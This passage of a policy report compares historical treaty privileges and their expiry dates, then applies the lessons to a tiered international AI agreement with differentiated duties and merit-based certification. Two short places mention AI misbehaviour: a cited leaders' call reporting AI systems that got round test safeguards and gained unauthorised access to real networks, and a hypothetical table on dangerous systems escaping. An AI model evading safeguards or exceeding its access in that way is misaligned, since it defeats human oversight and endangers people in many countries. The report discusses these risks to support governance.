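By 2004 several poor countries also wanted more time. Their quotas had guaranteed them a share of rich markets, which they expected to lose to China. UNCTAD reported that Mauritius, supported by Bangladesh and Nepal, asked for an emergency WTO meeting. But the importing countries had already notified the WTO that they would remove the quotas on time, and they did.

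New limits on Chinese textiles followed within months. When China joined the WTO, it accepted a special clause that let other members temporarily restrict its textiles, and American producers petitioned under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China*. The United States imposed temporary quotas on three categories of Chinese clothing on 13 May 2005, according to the South China Morning Post's *The slow unravelling*. In June, China agreed to limit the growth of ten kinds of exports to the European Union to between 8 and 12.5 per cent a year until the end of 2007, according to DW's *EU, China Settle Textiles Row* (2005). A deal with the United States that November covered 22 categories from 2006 to 2008, according to AGOA.info's *Memorandum of Understanding China* (2005). Most exporters were thus free of quotas on the promised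 day, but China waited up to four more years, until the special clause and the last of the limits expired at the end of 2008.

The European Union's older members also lifted a temporary restriction by its deadline. When eight Central and Eastern European countries joined in May 2004, existing members could keep their workers out of national labour markets for up to seven years, in phases of two, three and two years. A government could restrict access for the first two years without giving a reason, and had to notify the European Commission to continue for three more. It could restrict access for the last two only if it cited a serious disturbance to its labour market, or the threat of one. The new members could in return restrict workers from any country that restricted theirs. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once, while Germany and Austria kept restrictions until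 the last day allowed, 30 April 2011.

The same rule met more resistance when it applied to Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007. In late 2013 dozens of British members of parliament backed a proposal to keep the restrictions until 2018. The government let them lapse that December, since keeping them would have broken EU law. The Commission could have sued Britain, and a Romanian worker could have relied on EU law in a British court. Lawfully extending the seven-year limit would have required amending the accession treaty, and Romania could have refused to ratify the change. Britain eventually ended free movement by leaving the Union.

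### Privileges that outlived their dates, or never had one

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed an unlimited treaty, but Italy, West Germany and others wanted a time limit. Under the compromise in Article X, the parties would meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article did not list simple expiry as an option. On 11 May 1995, at a conference in New York, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, after more than a hundred states had sponsored a resolution in favour.

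The five nuclear powers could not have done this alone, so the states in the lower tier had considerable bargaining power. Some of them, including Indonesia, wanted renewable 25-year terms, which would have preserved that power. They instead accepted a package of political commitments, including a stronger review process, a resolution on the Middle East and a treaty banning nuclear tests. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force.

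Most of the lower tier had its own reason to extend the treaty. Its expiry would have released non-nuclear states from their promises without eliminating any of the five nuclear powers' warheads. Egypt, for example, might have welcomed that freedom for itself but not for its neighbours. An end date gives the lower tier little leverage if it fears expiry as much as the upper tier does.

China's terms of entry to the WTO produced a different failure. A country may impose an anti-dumping duty on goods that exporters sell abroad for less than at home. China's terms let other members ignore its home prices and use another country's, on the grounds that the Chinese state distorted prices. If a box of bolts sells for €10 in Europe and €10.50 in China, the dumping margin is 5 per cent. If investigators instead use a price of €16 from a third country, the margin is 60 per cent.

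Under the accession protocol, one subparagraph, which allowed this method, would expire after fifteen years, on 11 December 2016. China thought the method had to end with it. The United States and the European Union replied that the rest of the clause, and older trade rules, still allowed them to reject distorted prices. China filed complaints against both the day after the expiry. The American authorities continued to treat China as a non-market economy. In 2017 the EU adopted a new law that names no country but lets the Commission use foreign prices where it finds "significant distortions" by the state. The Commission's first report on such distortions was about China. China suspended its case against the EU in 2019, reportedly after a draft ruling went against it, and let the case lapse a year later.

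The same protocol also gave importing countries the right to restrict surges of Chinese goods, and that right lapsed without a dispute in 2013. Both rights had an expiry date, but the protocol ended the entire section on surges and only one subparagraph of the section on anti-dumping. The sentences around that subparagraph stayed in place, so importing countries could argue about what remained of the right.

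The Security Council veto has a review clause but no end date. At San Francisco in 1945, small states that disliked the veto won a promise that the General Assembly would consider, at its tenth annual session, whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. Under Article 109, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could call the conference, and no permanent member could veto that decision. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the time. The committee never chose one, and the conference has never taken place. Even if it had, any permanent member could have blocked an amendment.

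*(Re)discovering the continent* argues that states supplying most of an agreement's money or power will usually demand special procedural rights first. These states give up little by promising to review those rights later if they can refuse the result.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 created a tier that ended because the lower party could leave. It limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes it in a survey of how eight treaty regimes handle exit. Any party could terminate the treaty for everyone with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan, which resented its ratio, gave notice in December 1934. The treaty ended at the close of 1936, which gave Japan legal equality and was followed by a naval arms race.

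### Dated limits on Iran

By contrast, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set expiry dates for restrictions on a weaker state. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limit on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years, and the limits on the enrichment level and the stockpile were to last fifteen. The Security Council was due to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme on 18 October 2025.

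Iran did not reach the closing date in its nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. One reason he gave was that the limits would expire whether or not Iran had become more trustworthy. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused it of serious breaches and started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned that September, three weeks before the closing date. Iran, Russia and China dispute that restoring them was lawful.

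Once a party complained, the Council had thirty days to vote to continue sanctions relief, and if it didn't, the sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore end the relief by vetoing its continuation. Iran had no comparable way to make the United States return to the deal, and its own breaches gave the Europeans legal grounds to restore sanctions. So a weaker state can lose the benefit of an expiry date if stronger states can leave or reverse the deal before that date.

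### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions from the background to these cases and those in earlier sections. The rows down to Iran cover terms that favour stronger states or restrict weaker ones, and the rest cover relief for weaker states.

| Tier | What triggers its end | Default | Who decides | Who gains from delay | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textile quotas | date, 2005 | lapses | nobody; no extension allowed | textile makers in rich countries, some quota holders | ended on time, with curbs on China until 2008 |
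| EU curbs on new members' workers | date, seven years after entry | lapses | each older member, but only until the date | governments worried about jobs and wages | ended on time |
| Special restrictions on Chinese import surges | date, 2013 | lapses | nobody | importers' industries | ended on time |
| Special anti-dumping method for China | date, 2016 | disputed | importing countries, subject to WTO rulings | importers' industries | continues on other legal grounds |
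| Recognised nuclear arsenals | decision after 25 years | unclear | majority of the parties | the five nuclear powers | indefinite since 1995 |
| Security Council veto | none | continues | two thirds of UN members, including all five holders | the five holders | continues |
| Naval ratios | notice by any party | continues | any one party | the United States and Britain | Japan ended them in 1936 |
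| Limits on Iran | series of dates | lapse, unless sanctions return | the other parties and the Security Council | governments that fear Iran's programme | US withdrew in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| CFC delay | date, 2010 | lapses | both groups of parties together | makers and users of CFCs in developing countries | ended on time, with later illegal production |
| Developing-country status in the ozone treaty | none | continues | in practice, the country itself | the country | few have left |
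| Developing-country status in the WTO | none | continues | the country itself | the country | some gave up benefits and kept the status |
| Export-subsidy exemption | income of $1,000 per person | lapses | a formula | subsidised exporters | India crossed the line, but the ruling never became binding |
| India's delay on drug patents | date, 2005 | lapses | other members, by waiver | makers of copied drugs | ended on time |
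| LDCs' patent exemption | date or leaving the LDC list | lapses unless LDCs ask for more | WTO members, who must grant a justified request | LDCs | extended to 2034 |
| Climate lists | none | continue | the parties, in practice with the country's consent | rich unlisted countries | nearly unchanged since 1992 |
| World Bank's cheapest loans | income and credit tests | continue until a decision | the Bank and its donors | the borrower | countries leave, sometimes late, and some return |
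| EU tariff preferences | three years above an income line | lapse | the EU | the country's exporters | ended for China and others in 2015 |
| LDC list | criteria, then a date | exit on the date | UN General Assembly | exporters who use LDC preferences | Laos left in 2026; Bangladesh and Nepal got until 2029 |

### What the punctual endings share

The textile quotas, the labour curbs and the right to restrict Chinese import surges all had a final date in the treaty. The states that benefited could not extend them by themselves, and somebody else could act if they tried.

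For textiles, a monitoring body of ten members and a chair handled part of the enforcement. Members appointed by the countries in a dispute could not block its consensus on that dispute, and unresolved cases could go to the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body. The latter could change how fast a country's quotas had to grow as a penalty for breaking the rules, but the WTO agreement did not allow it to change the final date.

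None of the other privileges had all three features. The anti-dumping method had an end date and a court, but the importing countries could rebuild much of it in their own laws. Neither the nuclear arsenals nor the veto had an end date. Koremenos (2012) contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment provisions, with the coffee agreements, which have detailed ones, and argues that states may leave such provisions out by design. In Iran's case the dates were clear, but nobody could enforce them against the United States.

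The relief cases fit fairly well. The CFC delay and India's patent deadline had final dates that the beneficiaries could not move alone, and both dates held. The LDCs' patent exemption also had an end date, but the LDCs had a right to ask for more time, and the date has moved repeatedly. India's exemption for export subsidies lapsed by formula, but the WTO's appeal court stopped working soon afterwards, which left the expiry without an enforcer.

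The naval treaty is the clearest exception, because it had no enforcer and no fixed end. It ended because Japan used its right to terminate. A lower tier could therefore benefit from an equally powerful right to leave, provided its members are strong enough to use that right and everyone can live with the consequences.

### How much the comparison can prove

This evidence is thin. All three privileges with the full set of features ended on time, and of the five others, only the naval ratios ended in a way the treaty provided for. If the full set had been assigned at random to three of the eight cases, the chance that all three would be among the four that ended as their treaties provided is about one in fourteen. That would be mildly interesting in a random sample, but these are famous cases chosen by hand, and anyone who knows how a case turned out can easily see the right features in its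 text.

A more serious difficulty is that the three successes all concern trade or jobs, while the privileges without a final date concern war and nuclear weapons. Agreements in these fields are also designed differently. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, almost half of the economic agreements in the sample have formal punishment provisions, but far fewer of the security agreements do. So it is hard to tell whether a firm date and an enforcer make a privilege end, or whether states accept both mainly in fields where losing would not hurt them much.

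The last possibility probably explains at least part of the pattern. Governments knew in 1994 that they were promising to end the quotas in 2005, and those that could not accept this would have refused to sign. Finke surveyed eight treaty regimes, mostly dealing with weapons, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the regime completely once it has served its purpose. They focus on what happens when a state wants to leave early.

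A better test would start from Koremenos's random sample. Before looking at the outcomes, researchers could pick out the agreements that give one side an advantage with an end date. They could then check what each side was allowed to do a year after the advantage was due to end. They could also compare economic agreements with and without an enforcer, which would remove some of the effect of differences in subject matter.

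### Did the quotas end because they had lost their value?

A sceptic could say that the legal details hardly matter, because states keep a privilege for as long as it is useful and then drop it. On this view, rich countries gave up the textile quotas because their factories had already closed or moved abroad, leaving the quotas little to protect.

Prices can show whether a quota was still limiting imports, because removing one that wasn't should leave them unchanged. Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, compared American import prices before and after the quotas ended. In 2005 the price of Chinese goods fell by 38 per cent in the categories where quotas had been restrictive. Prices in the other categories changed little, so cheaper cotton or a general fall in Chinese costs is unlikely to explain the drop. Chinese exporters also began to send lower-quality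 goods in the previously restricted categories, as economists would expect, because a limit on the number of shirts gives a factory reason to fill it with expensive ones.

Quantities also changed. Khandelwal, Brambilla and Schott found in *China's Experience under the Multifiber Arrangement* that China's exports to the United States surged when the system ended, while those of nearly all other regions fell. Tantillo, who spoke for the American textile industry, estimated that the last step would affect more than $60 billion of imports. The producers' behaviour also suggests that the end of the quotas mattered, since they had kept the most useful ones until the last day and were asking for new ones within months. The simple version of the sceptic's claim is therefore wrong about textiles.

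The textile quotas were valuable to textile companies but a cost to the importing countries as a whole. Shoppers paid more for clothes, and because the exporting countries administered the quotas, much of the extra money went to foreign companies that held licences and none went to the importing country's treasury. Rich countries had also promised to open their textile markets partly in return for the TRIPS patent rules, so keeping the quotas would have endangered a deal that American drug and software companies wanted.

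The other two privileges that ended on time give this version mixed support. The United States had used its right to restrict Chinese import surges only once, on tyres in 2009, so it lost little when the right expired in 2013. The labour curbs mattered more to the governments that had them, since Germany and Austria used all seven years, but German employers wanted the workers the curbs kept out.

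The law probably made a difference only in close cases. A government facing loud demands from one industry could answer that it had no legal way to grant them, and could point to what its other industries would lose if it did. That helps when a privilege benefits one group in a country at the expense of everyone else there. Nuclear weapons and the veto benefit the state itself, and the five governments that have both never agreed to a date for giving up either. A lead in advanced AI would probably be similar, because it promises military and economic power to the whole country. In none of these cases did a leading state give up an advantage of that kind because a treaty deadline had passed.

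## Differentiated duties in an AI agreement: who should owe more

A deadline alone is unlikely to make a leading state give up a useful advantage, but an agreement could require that state to take on heavier duties for as long as it keeps the advantage. Several proposals for AI governance already ask more of some parties than of others. They differ on whether to sort states into classes or put the heavier duties directly on companies.

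### Proposals so far

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) borrows most clearly from the climate and trade treaties. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event, and experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the study. It proposes a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", under which a country's obligations would depend on its level of development, technological capacity and state of governance. An appendix names both CBDR and SDT as relevant experience. Leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones), and affected parties would have a right to supervise them.

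All three criteria measure what a country can do rather than how much danger it creates. They can also conflict. China could claim lighter duties based on its level of development but would owe heavier ones based on its technology, and the proposal doesn't rank the two criteria.

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) warn against imposing one set of rules on every developing country. If a country without a basic data protection law copied the EU's AI Act, its few qualified officials might spend all their time on compliance formalities. For the states with the least capacity, they suggest three phases: first, data protection, transparent procurement and training for regulators; then local-language datasets and supervised trials of new systems; and finally the evaluation of models.

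To pay for this, they want the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and richer southern countries to open a joint financing window. It would give each region a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end graphics processing units, and each LDC three to five certified technical regulators within three years. The UN Secretary-General's report on the subject discusses "voluntary financing options", and his proposed fund of about three billion dollars depends on pledges, so no state would have to contribute.

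Finland and Norway took a different approach in September 2026. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes separate demands of three groups:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
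- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent, and that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds. India had not signed by 24 September either. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some absentees might prefer to launch their own text. France and Britain have since pursued separate initiatives.

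The call differentiates duties by role but puts all states in one class, although its signatories say that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That comparison should worry lower-tier states, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only non-nuclear states to accept the agency's full inspections, while the five nuclear powers open selected civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency on that model would apply its strictest inspections to the countries with the least AI development to inspect.

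The Paris declaration of November also divides duties by role. Developers promised to build in ways to interrupt their models and to evaluate them for malicious use and loss of control, with non-sensitive results going into a public directory. But the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

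### What contribution and capacity each support

If duties depend on contribution to the risk, incumbents should owe the most. The September call mentions AI systems that got round test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real networks, and only a few companies in a few states build systems that capable. Those states should accept the strictest testing, outside audits of their laboratories' security and rapid reporting of incidents, and should pay most of the cost of oversight.

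Past contributions matter less for AI than for the climate. Carbon dioxide from 1900 is still warming the planet, whereas a model that a company trained in 2023 and later deleted poses no further danger. (A model that anyone can download is more like an emission, since nobody can recall it.) Negotiators could therefore base each state's duties mainly on what its companies are training now. Those duties would grow when a state's companies began training models and soon shrink if they stopped, without anyone having to amend a list.

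A levy on private AI investment shows how this might work. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited by Cai and Guan. A 1 per cent levy would raise about $2.9 billion from the United States, nearly the whole target of the UN fund, and $124 million from China. As with emissions, the choice of measure largely determines who pays. Private investment leaves out government money, which matters more in China, so American negotiators would probably demand another measure, such as the computing power each country uses for training.

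Differences in capacity are a reason to give poorer states more time and help. They also strengthen the case for asking more of incumbents, which employ most of the people who can test an advanced model. In climate agreements the two grounds conflicted for states such as Ukraine and Singapore, but a state with frontier laboratories can nearly always afford its share. In an AI agreement they would mainly conflict for a country like Norway, which is rich but trains no frontier models. It would owe money and expertise but have little to audit.

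Neither creating more risk nor having more capacity gives incumbents a sole right to build. If a state owes more because it creates more risk, it makes no sense to let it create even more while forbidding others to start. An incumbent may have the greatest capacity to build safely, but that supports a safety standard that any state can try to meet. The climate convention gave rich countries an earlier and heavier burden because of their greater capacity, but it didn't entitle them to emit what others had to give up.

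### Duties that can wait and limits that cannot

Whether a poor state can safely have more time depends on how much its delay could harm other countries. Malawians would bear most of the harm if Malawi set up an AI regulator in 2035 instead of 2030. But if any state allows a dangerous training run in 2030, people in other countries could be harmed too, and later compliance may not be able to undo the damage.

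| Duty | Who owes it | Can it wait? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training above an agreed danger threshold without agreed safeguards | every state | no |
| Securing dangerous systems against theft and escape | every state that hosts one | no |
| Opening data centres to inspection | every state | only while they are too small for such a training run |
| Reporting serious incidents | developers and their governments | not for frontier developers; others can start later |
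| Setting up a national regulator and data protection law | every state | yes, until a set date and with help |
| Paying for oversight and aid | mainly incumbents | no |

The danger threshold is the level of compute or capability above which the parties agree that a system could cause a catastrophe. The first row holds only if the upper tier obeys it too, so the model agreement would have to make that tier's licences conditional on meeting the safeguards first. Some limits could bind everybody from the start. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that states should begin with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, ChannelNews reported.

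The third row needs a trigger as well as a date, because a country's data centres can grow quickly. Cai and Guan, for example, propose regional computing centres. A centre with 10,000 chips could complete 10^25 operations in about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent chips. That total is the highest of the training limits in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. The aid meant to compensate the lower tier would thus give it the means to break the limit. The grace period for inspections should therefore end on a fixed date or when a centre of that size opens, whichever comes first. Cai and Guan's phases need the same trigger, since they leave model evaluation until the end.

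### Why a late state matters more than it did for ozone

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1983 why one person's failure can matter little in some joint efforts and ruin others. The amount provided of some shared goods is the sum of everyone's contributions, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, while for others it is only the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). He imagined an island where each resident maintains the sea wall on his own land. A flood comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built theirs.

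Emissions add up, so one state's delay undoes only part of what a treaty achieves. Suppose ten states each emit 100 units a year and agree to halve this at once, but one gets a ten-year delay. Over the decade they emit 5,500 units instead of 5,000. Without an agreement they would have emitted 10,000, so they still achieve 90 per cent of the planned cut. This is why the ozone treaty could tolerate late states. Even the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China slowed the ozone layer's recovery without cancelling what other countries had done.

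Suppose ten states each host one dangerous AI system. Each year, a secured system has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen or escaping, and an unsecured one has a 10 per cent chance.

| | Chance of at least one theft or escape in a year | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten secured | 1% | 10% |
| Nine secured, one ten years late | 11% | 68% |
| None secured | 65% | almost 100% |

If one of the ten states is late, nine tenths of the work is done, but the yearly risk is still about eleven times what it would be if all ten had complied. The nine secured systems do reduce the risk, so this isn't a pure weakest-link case. The percentages are invented, and the example assumes that accidents in different states are independent and that one is enough to cause a disaster everywhere. If a stolen system did only local damage, the harms would add up much as emissions do. The harms from fraud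 and harassment with ordinary AI tools probably add up this way, so a grace period for rules on these would be fairly safe.

The World Internet Conference study makes a similar claim, that a regulatory gap in a single country could become a risk for the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. The claim is hard to reconcile with the study's proposal for lighter duties, unless the firm limits still apply in full to every country.

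The late state in the example adds risk because it hosts a dangerous system, whatever its income. A country that hosts no such system adds no risk by being late. The weakest protection is therefore probably in an incumbent's territory at present, so this argument supports strict duties there first.

Hirshleifer also described goods for which only the best effort counts. Safety research may be one of them, since a single laboratory that finds a reliable way to control advanced systems could help everybody. Others would benefit only if that laboratory shared its method, so the argument supports a duty to publish safety findings. Incumbents might cite the same argument as a reason to let them carry on while others stop, but it gives no reason to limit the search to two countries.

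### Objections to unequal duties

Developers could relocate to states with lighter duties, and some states that claim developing-country status elsewhere are rich enough to attract them. Cai and Guan note that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are using sovereign wealth funds and cheap energy to become regional AI hubs. Both have developing-country status in the ozone treaty. If negotiators copied that treaty's list of developing countries, some of the world's larger data centres could get extra time to comply.

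Companies gain nothing by moving to avoid firm limits if inspectors can enforce those limits everywhere. The remaining duties can apply to the developer wherever it works, so that an American company training a model in Abu Dhabi owes the same audits as it would in Texas. Because a company could still transfer its ownership abroad, the host state needs duties of its own once a large data centre opens. The grace period would then cover only the duties that a ministry lacks the staff to carry out.

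Relief from duties may also be worth little to the countries that get it. Kenya has no frontier laboratory to audit, so it gains nothing from an exemption from audits. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that countries unable to develop their own advanced models or obtain the hardware will have to choose between "dependence and weakness". Lighter duties would not make these countries less dependent or less weak.

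This objection is largely correct. Extra time saves a small regulator some work, but most of the compensation would have to come from what the upper tier provides. Even basic hardware is hard to afford. According to the World Internet Conference study, graphics processing units often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income per person, as they cost developed countries.

The upper tier may not meet its duties, though, as the LDCs found with technology transfer under the patent agreement. The World Internet Conference study still lists that agreement's provisions on technology transfer as relevant experience for AI. A levy would be safer than a pledge, because a developer could be required to pay it before receiving a licence for a large training run. But governments would still have to collect the money and pass it on, and an American administration that opposes global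 regulation is unlikely to agree to a levy.

Negotiators should also decide in advance what happens if the promised aid falls short. For the duties that can wait, an AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's protection for developing countries in that situation. Copying it for the firm limits would be unsafe, because a shortfall in aid would then excuse a dangerous training run. A safer penalty for a shortfall would be to cut the upper tier's own training.

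Others object to the delay any treaty involves. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, said of the September call that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws against the leading developers now, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. Few jurisdictions contain frontier laboratories, so much of what incumbents would owe could begin in domestic law. But neither the EU nor the American government can inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and a government can repeal its own law when a rival pulls ahead.

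### The five tests

Unequal duties can pass the status test if they depend on what a state hosts and trains. The United States would then owe more than Brazil because of the laboratories it hosts, and Brazil would owe the same if it hosted the same laboratories. But a rule that lets only the United States and China train above the threshold still grants a right based on status, even if both accept heavier duties in return.

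Authorship depends on who sets the threshold and the levy. Only 7 of the 193 UN members had taken part in all of seven recent initiatives on AI governance, and 118 had taken part in none, according to UN figures in the World Internet Conference study. The September call had broader participation, with signatories from Africa, Asia and the Gulf, but signing it gives a government no vote on later revisions. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends more on giving countries real capability than on giving them seats. A delegation without technical staff can do little with its vote, but aid is easier to cut when the recipients have no vote.

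On payment, a compulsory levy, deliveries with set dates and a penalty for default would pass, but voluntary pledges would not. These duties only partly meet the interest test, because incumbents may value their lead far more than what they pay for it. A higher charge would narrow that gap, but it would also give incumbents a reason to reject the agreement or pass the cost on to foreign users of their models.

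Unequal duties do not help a tiered agreement pass the exit test. Kenya could receive every payment on time, train its inspectors and secure its data centres, and still have no date or criterion for being allowed to build what the upper tier builds.

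## AI tiers that states can earn their way into

A merit-based tier would give Kenya such a criterion. Any state that met published standards for safety, security and verification would gain the right to build frontier systems or obtain them from others. Any state, including the United States and China, would lose that right if it stopped meeting the standards.

### Certifying states instead of companies

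Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (in practice, states), and national regulators would oversee companies. Its assessors would check whether a state had put the international standards into law and could enforce them. In one version, the state would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The thresholds for models and data centres are consistent, since 1,000 recent chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month.

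Certified states would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips and models. The organisation could require every certified state to write these bans into its own law. A government would then have to change the law to exempt a friendly state, whereas under most treaties violators go unpunished unless governments decide to act. Trager and colleagues concede that this stronger version could collapse if a state with a large market left.

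The scheme borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, and the United States can restrict airlines from a state that falls short. States have lost their standing and later regained it. For example, the American regulator downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States, and restored its rating in September 2023.

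Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and lists states with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures mostly measure whether countries have the right laws, which are easier to pass than to enforce.

Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for a state to buy chips, because exporting countries already apply other tests. They would also let states with frontier companies supervise those companies themselves, so that international inspectors don't learn technical secrets and spread them. Poorer states could hand the monitoring to the organisation. To support offering this service, the proposal cites Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections to lift maintenance.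 He said a sign that "the owner of the house has inspected it" would be less credible than one from an outside inspector. His point applies at least as well to American officials inspecting OpenAI, which the proposal would allow.

### "Trusted partners" and China's counter-offer

The American government's offer of access grew out of its June order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. At the G7 summit in Evian a few days later, officials discussed opening such models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders promised closer coordination on AI, but that the access scheme was still under discussion on the last day. President Macron expected progress within weeks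 and warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

A White House programme with the same name gives selected companies early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that demand for places was strong and that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, said that the administration began deciding in July who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

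Even Britain could not rely on access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official saying that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure American systems first, so Britain could have done nothing to gain access sooner. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the Telegraph.

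China made a rival offer on the last day of the G7 summit, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation. Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7 talks. On 16 July, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. No G7 or EU country had joined by late September, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

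The agreement sets no conditions on a member's political system or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If the 28 founders other than China shared all of these places equally, each would get about 36 a year.

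WAICO is more open than the American programme, but it isn't a merit tier, since joining apparently requires no proof that a state can keep a model secure. Stauffacher (2026) points out in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that China also releases several of its leading models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A state that failed every safety test could download such a model, and no judge could take it back. A merit tier can therefore control access only to models whose weights stay private.

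Some states will try to keep access to both blocs. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* reports that Brazil joined WAICO while drafting an AI law similar to the EU's, and warns that one bloc may not accept the other's certificates. If each bloc ran its own certifier, a state that failed with one could apply to the other, and both certifiers would have a reason to be lenient.

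### Conduct, capacity and alignment

Suppose Taveria, an invented middle-income state, applies for the right to license frontier training. It has one large data centre with well-protected model weights, and for three years it has admitted inspectors whenever they asked. Its AI regulator has six employees, none of whom can evaluate a frontier model. Taveria has also joined WAICO.

| Kind of criterion | What the judges ask | Result for Taveria | What could change the result |
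| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Does it secure model weights and accept inspections? | pass | a theft or a refused inspection |
| Capacity | Can its regulator find and stop a dangerous project? | fail | trained evaluators, or an international monitoring service |
| Alignment | Does it side with the bloc that controls access? | probably fails in an American bloc, might pass in a Chinese one | a new foreign policy, in Taveria or in the bloc |

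Taveria controls its conduct more directly than it controls the other criteria, so a conduct test best answers the apartheid charge. But a good record with ordinary systems is weak evidence about frontier ones, and six officials who can't evaluate a model may have missed problems. Judges therefore have good reason to test capacity as well, although that makes the standard more expensive to meet.

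Alignment has some connection to safety. Trager and colleagues expect aligned states to share sensitive information more readily, and Washington may reasonably fear a well-guarded laboratory in a hostile country more than one in Canada. But Nigeria can learn very little from Taveria's alliances about whether a Taverian system might escape. An election in Washington could also make Taveria fail the test even if Taveria itself changed nothing. One compromise would let exporters choose their customers but exclude alignment from the decision about who may build.

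Even a strict test of conduct and capacity couldn't yet show that a state's AI systems are safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the British institute said in 2024 that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Judges could confirm that Taveria guards its weights, but not that its next model will be harmless. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If the merit tier adopted that rule and nobody could supply the evidence, the tier would have no members, and the incumbents would have to stop too.

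### Would the incumbents qualify?

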